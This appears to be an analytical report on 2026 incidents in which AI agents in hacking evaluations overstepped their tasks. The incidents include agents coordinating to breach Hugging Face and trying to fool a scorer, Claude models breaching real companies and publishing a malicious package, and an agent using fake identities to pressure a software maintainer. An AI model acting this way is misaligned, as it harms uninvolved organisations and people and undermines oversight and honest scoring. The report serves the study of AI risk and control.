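Sharing discoveries made the group much more capable than any member alone. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way into some system. At least one will succeed about 86 per cent of the time, but if they all work alone, only two will get in on average. If the first to succeed tells 1,200 others how, they can all get in too.

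### What the agents wanted

The agents were mostly trying to find out how OpenAI would score their work. Within hours of the first message, they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and believed that a scorer would read the record of each attempt and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and many hoped to find its code or other clues at Hugging Face.

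The agents were steering hard towards a good score, but they wrongly predicted how to get one. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so they could have got a perfect score by submitting it.

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in getting infrastructure or passwords that all the agents could use, and 21 in helping other agents. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

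The August investigation found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. More than 90 per cent of those active on the message board at the time joined anyway. These findings did not support early reports suggesting that the agents hadn't understood what they were doing, including a July article in Fortune (2026) that said they may not have considered their work cheating. The investigation did support the view of a Hugging Face employee quoted in that article, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

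The agents were also inconsistent about which methods they found unacceptable. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent, which had found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system).

Some agents ran experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A desire for a high score doesn't fully explain this. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then decided that its own chances were already close to zero. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

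### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

All six were hacking exercises with fictional targets. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left a connection open. Claude used only basic techniques.

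In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Anthropic thinks the model assumed the company was part of the exercise, but reports the model explicitly reasoning this way in only two of the runs.

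Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site that programmers use. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Claude couldn't find a free number, and it tried several ways to get money for one without success, so it went back and found an email provider that worked. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

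During an exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later determined that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise, and it stopped without being told to.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That explanation fits the research model well, since it attacked while it had a false belief and stopped when the belief changed. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, and Mythos 5 falls in between, because its false belief was also very convenient for finishing the task.

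### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent), and the other five models took none in 44 runs. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

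In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. SC Media (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer, and that the agent then tried to discredit him from another fake account. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

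The agent had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. Mistakes in some instructions had also led agents to believe they couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

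### Removing one ingredient

OpenAI had already unintentionally tested what happens when people remove only the access. Agents had been leaving each other notes in its software store since May and had used the store to reach the internet. After their activity crashed the store, OpenAI blocked the known routes and rebuilt it on 5 and 6 July, which erased the notes. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to exchange messages and get online.

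Each of these agents had started afresh, so none was resuming an old plan. But most ran on a model that had trained while the earlier message board existed. OpenAI had removed the openings it knew about without changing the model's skill or its tendency to look for openings.

The table gives a rough judgement of whether removing each ingredient would have prevented each event. "Skill" means technical skill beyond that of an ordinary hacker.

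| | Skill | Persistence | Reach | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, if people had found every opening |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5's software package | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The research model | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| AISI's most serious case | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Access appears to explain these events best, since closing it would have prevented all of them, but less skilled agents need larger openings. Anthropic's models used basic techniques through an open connection. OpenAI's agents had access only to a store of software packages they needed for their work, and they reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. As models get better at finding flaws, more of the access that people believe they have closed will turn out to be open.

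There is good evidence that persistence mattered at OpenAI. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent that could report "this task seems impossible" and stop would probably have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting this and stopping.

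The "yes" answers for reach are partly true by definition, since an agent that never leaves its task can't do harm outside it. A more informative question is whether people can limit reach without losing the other ingredients. Anthropic's research model stopped once it understood where it was, even though it still had its skill and its open connection. But this was only one run, and the model had already broken into a company before it stopped.

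After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The model is no less skilled under those conditions, so its willingness to leave the task seems fairly adjustable. A hundredfold drop might still not be enough with this many agents. If 1 agent in 100 would otherwise break into something, the drop would leave 1 in 10,000, or two in a group of 20,000. In July, a single agent's request for help was enough to start the message board.

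### What each view can claim

People who worry about AI's broad capacity to steer outcomes can point out that agents overcame obstacles far outside their assignments, as Gillen and Barnett would expect. Mythos 5's search for an email address is the clearest example, because it required almost no technical skill. The agent needed a chain of things, and when one route failed, it went back and tried another. The fake identities in AISI's case also had little to do with breaking into a simulated network.

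OpenAI's training records are further evidence of breadth, because they show similar behaviour in tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI describes an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't open, and tried to attack the software store to get them. Another needed a file about proteins and left the first known note asking other agents for it. A third had no tool for setting the time on a social media post, so it took control of its test computer to change the time. In some such cases, training rewarded the agent for finishing, which strengthened the habit. The model therefore seems to have learned a general way of dealing with missing tools from short tasks in several fields, which it later used in the hacking test.

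The opposing reading is that the incidents resulted from strong hacking skills, badly configured systems and models' pursuit of a test score. All three organisations had asked their agents to break into systems, so attacking the wrong one was a fairly small step. The agents also seem to have sought access for a limited purpose. The coordinator targeted Hugging Face's systems because they might be connected to its own test, and appeared to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. Anthropic also says that none of its models tried to copy itself to an outside system or deliberately escape.

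This reading explains the agents' motive well but understates what they did. To improve a short-term score, hundreds of agents carried out several days of organised work against a company that had nothing to do with the score. The cases are therefore evidence against the idea that an AI with modest aims will use only modest means. They are much weaker evidence that agents want power for its own sake.

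Barak and Edelman could fairly reply that none of this required long foresight. The agents usually learned quickly whether an attempt had worked, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. But the agents did turn a small permission into much wider access, so their capability gave them power.

The case for leaving out autonomy is strong here too, since no person approved the individual steps. The attack failed when it needed a person's approval, in this case the open-source maintainer's. But approval helps only if agents know whose approval counts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

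The incidents hardly tested the most worrying premise of the steering argument, that capable agents will treat human correction as one more obstacle. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but very rarely about hiding from people. When Hugging Face shut them out, some of the remaining agents decided to wait. This is mildly reassuring, but we would expect the same behavior from agents that didn't think anyone was watching or that had little to gain by resisting.

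### How people stopped the agents, and what the reports leave out

People regained control in every case, so none of these events was a full loss of control, but some went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI admits that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert connected suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the team on duty advised that they didn't need to stop it.

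Early on 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped running, probably because an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Other agents then spent six days breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, until an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and end the tests. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

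AISI acted much faster than Anthropic. It declared an incident on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all its runs within an hour. Anthropic's first breach happened in April, but the company didn't find it until late July. The two victims it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

The published cases aren't a random sample of what agents do. All of them came from hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, and the organisations published them because something went wrong. AI agents in ordinary use may behave much better. Other breaches may also remain undiscovered because the victims didn't notice them and the developer never searched its records.

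The rates also vary widely. Anthropic found unauthorised access in about 1 run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 1 in 5 of its runs with Mythos 5. The two organisations counted different things, and Anthropic's figure covers several models and many kinds of test. Still, such a large gap suggests that how often this happens depends heavily on the model, the difficulty of the task and what access people have left open. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often agents overstep in general.
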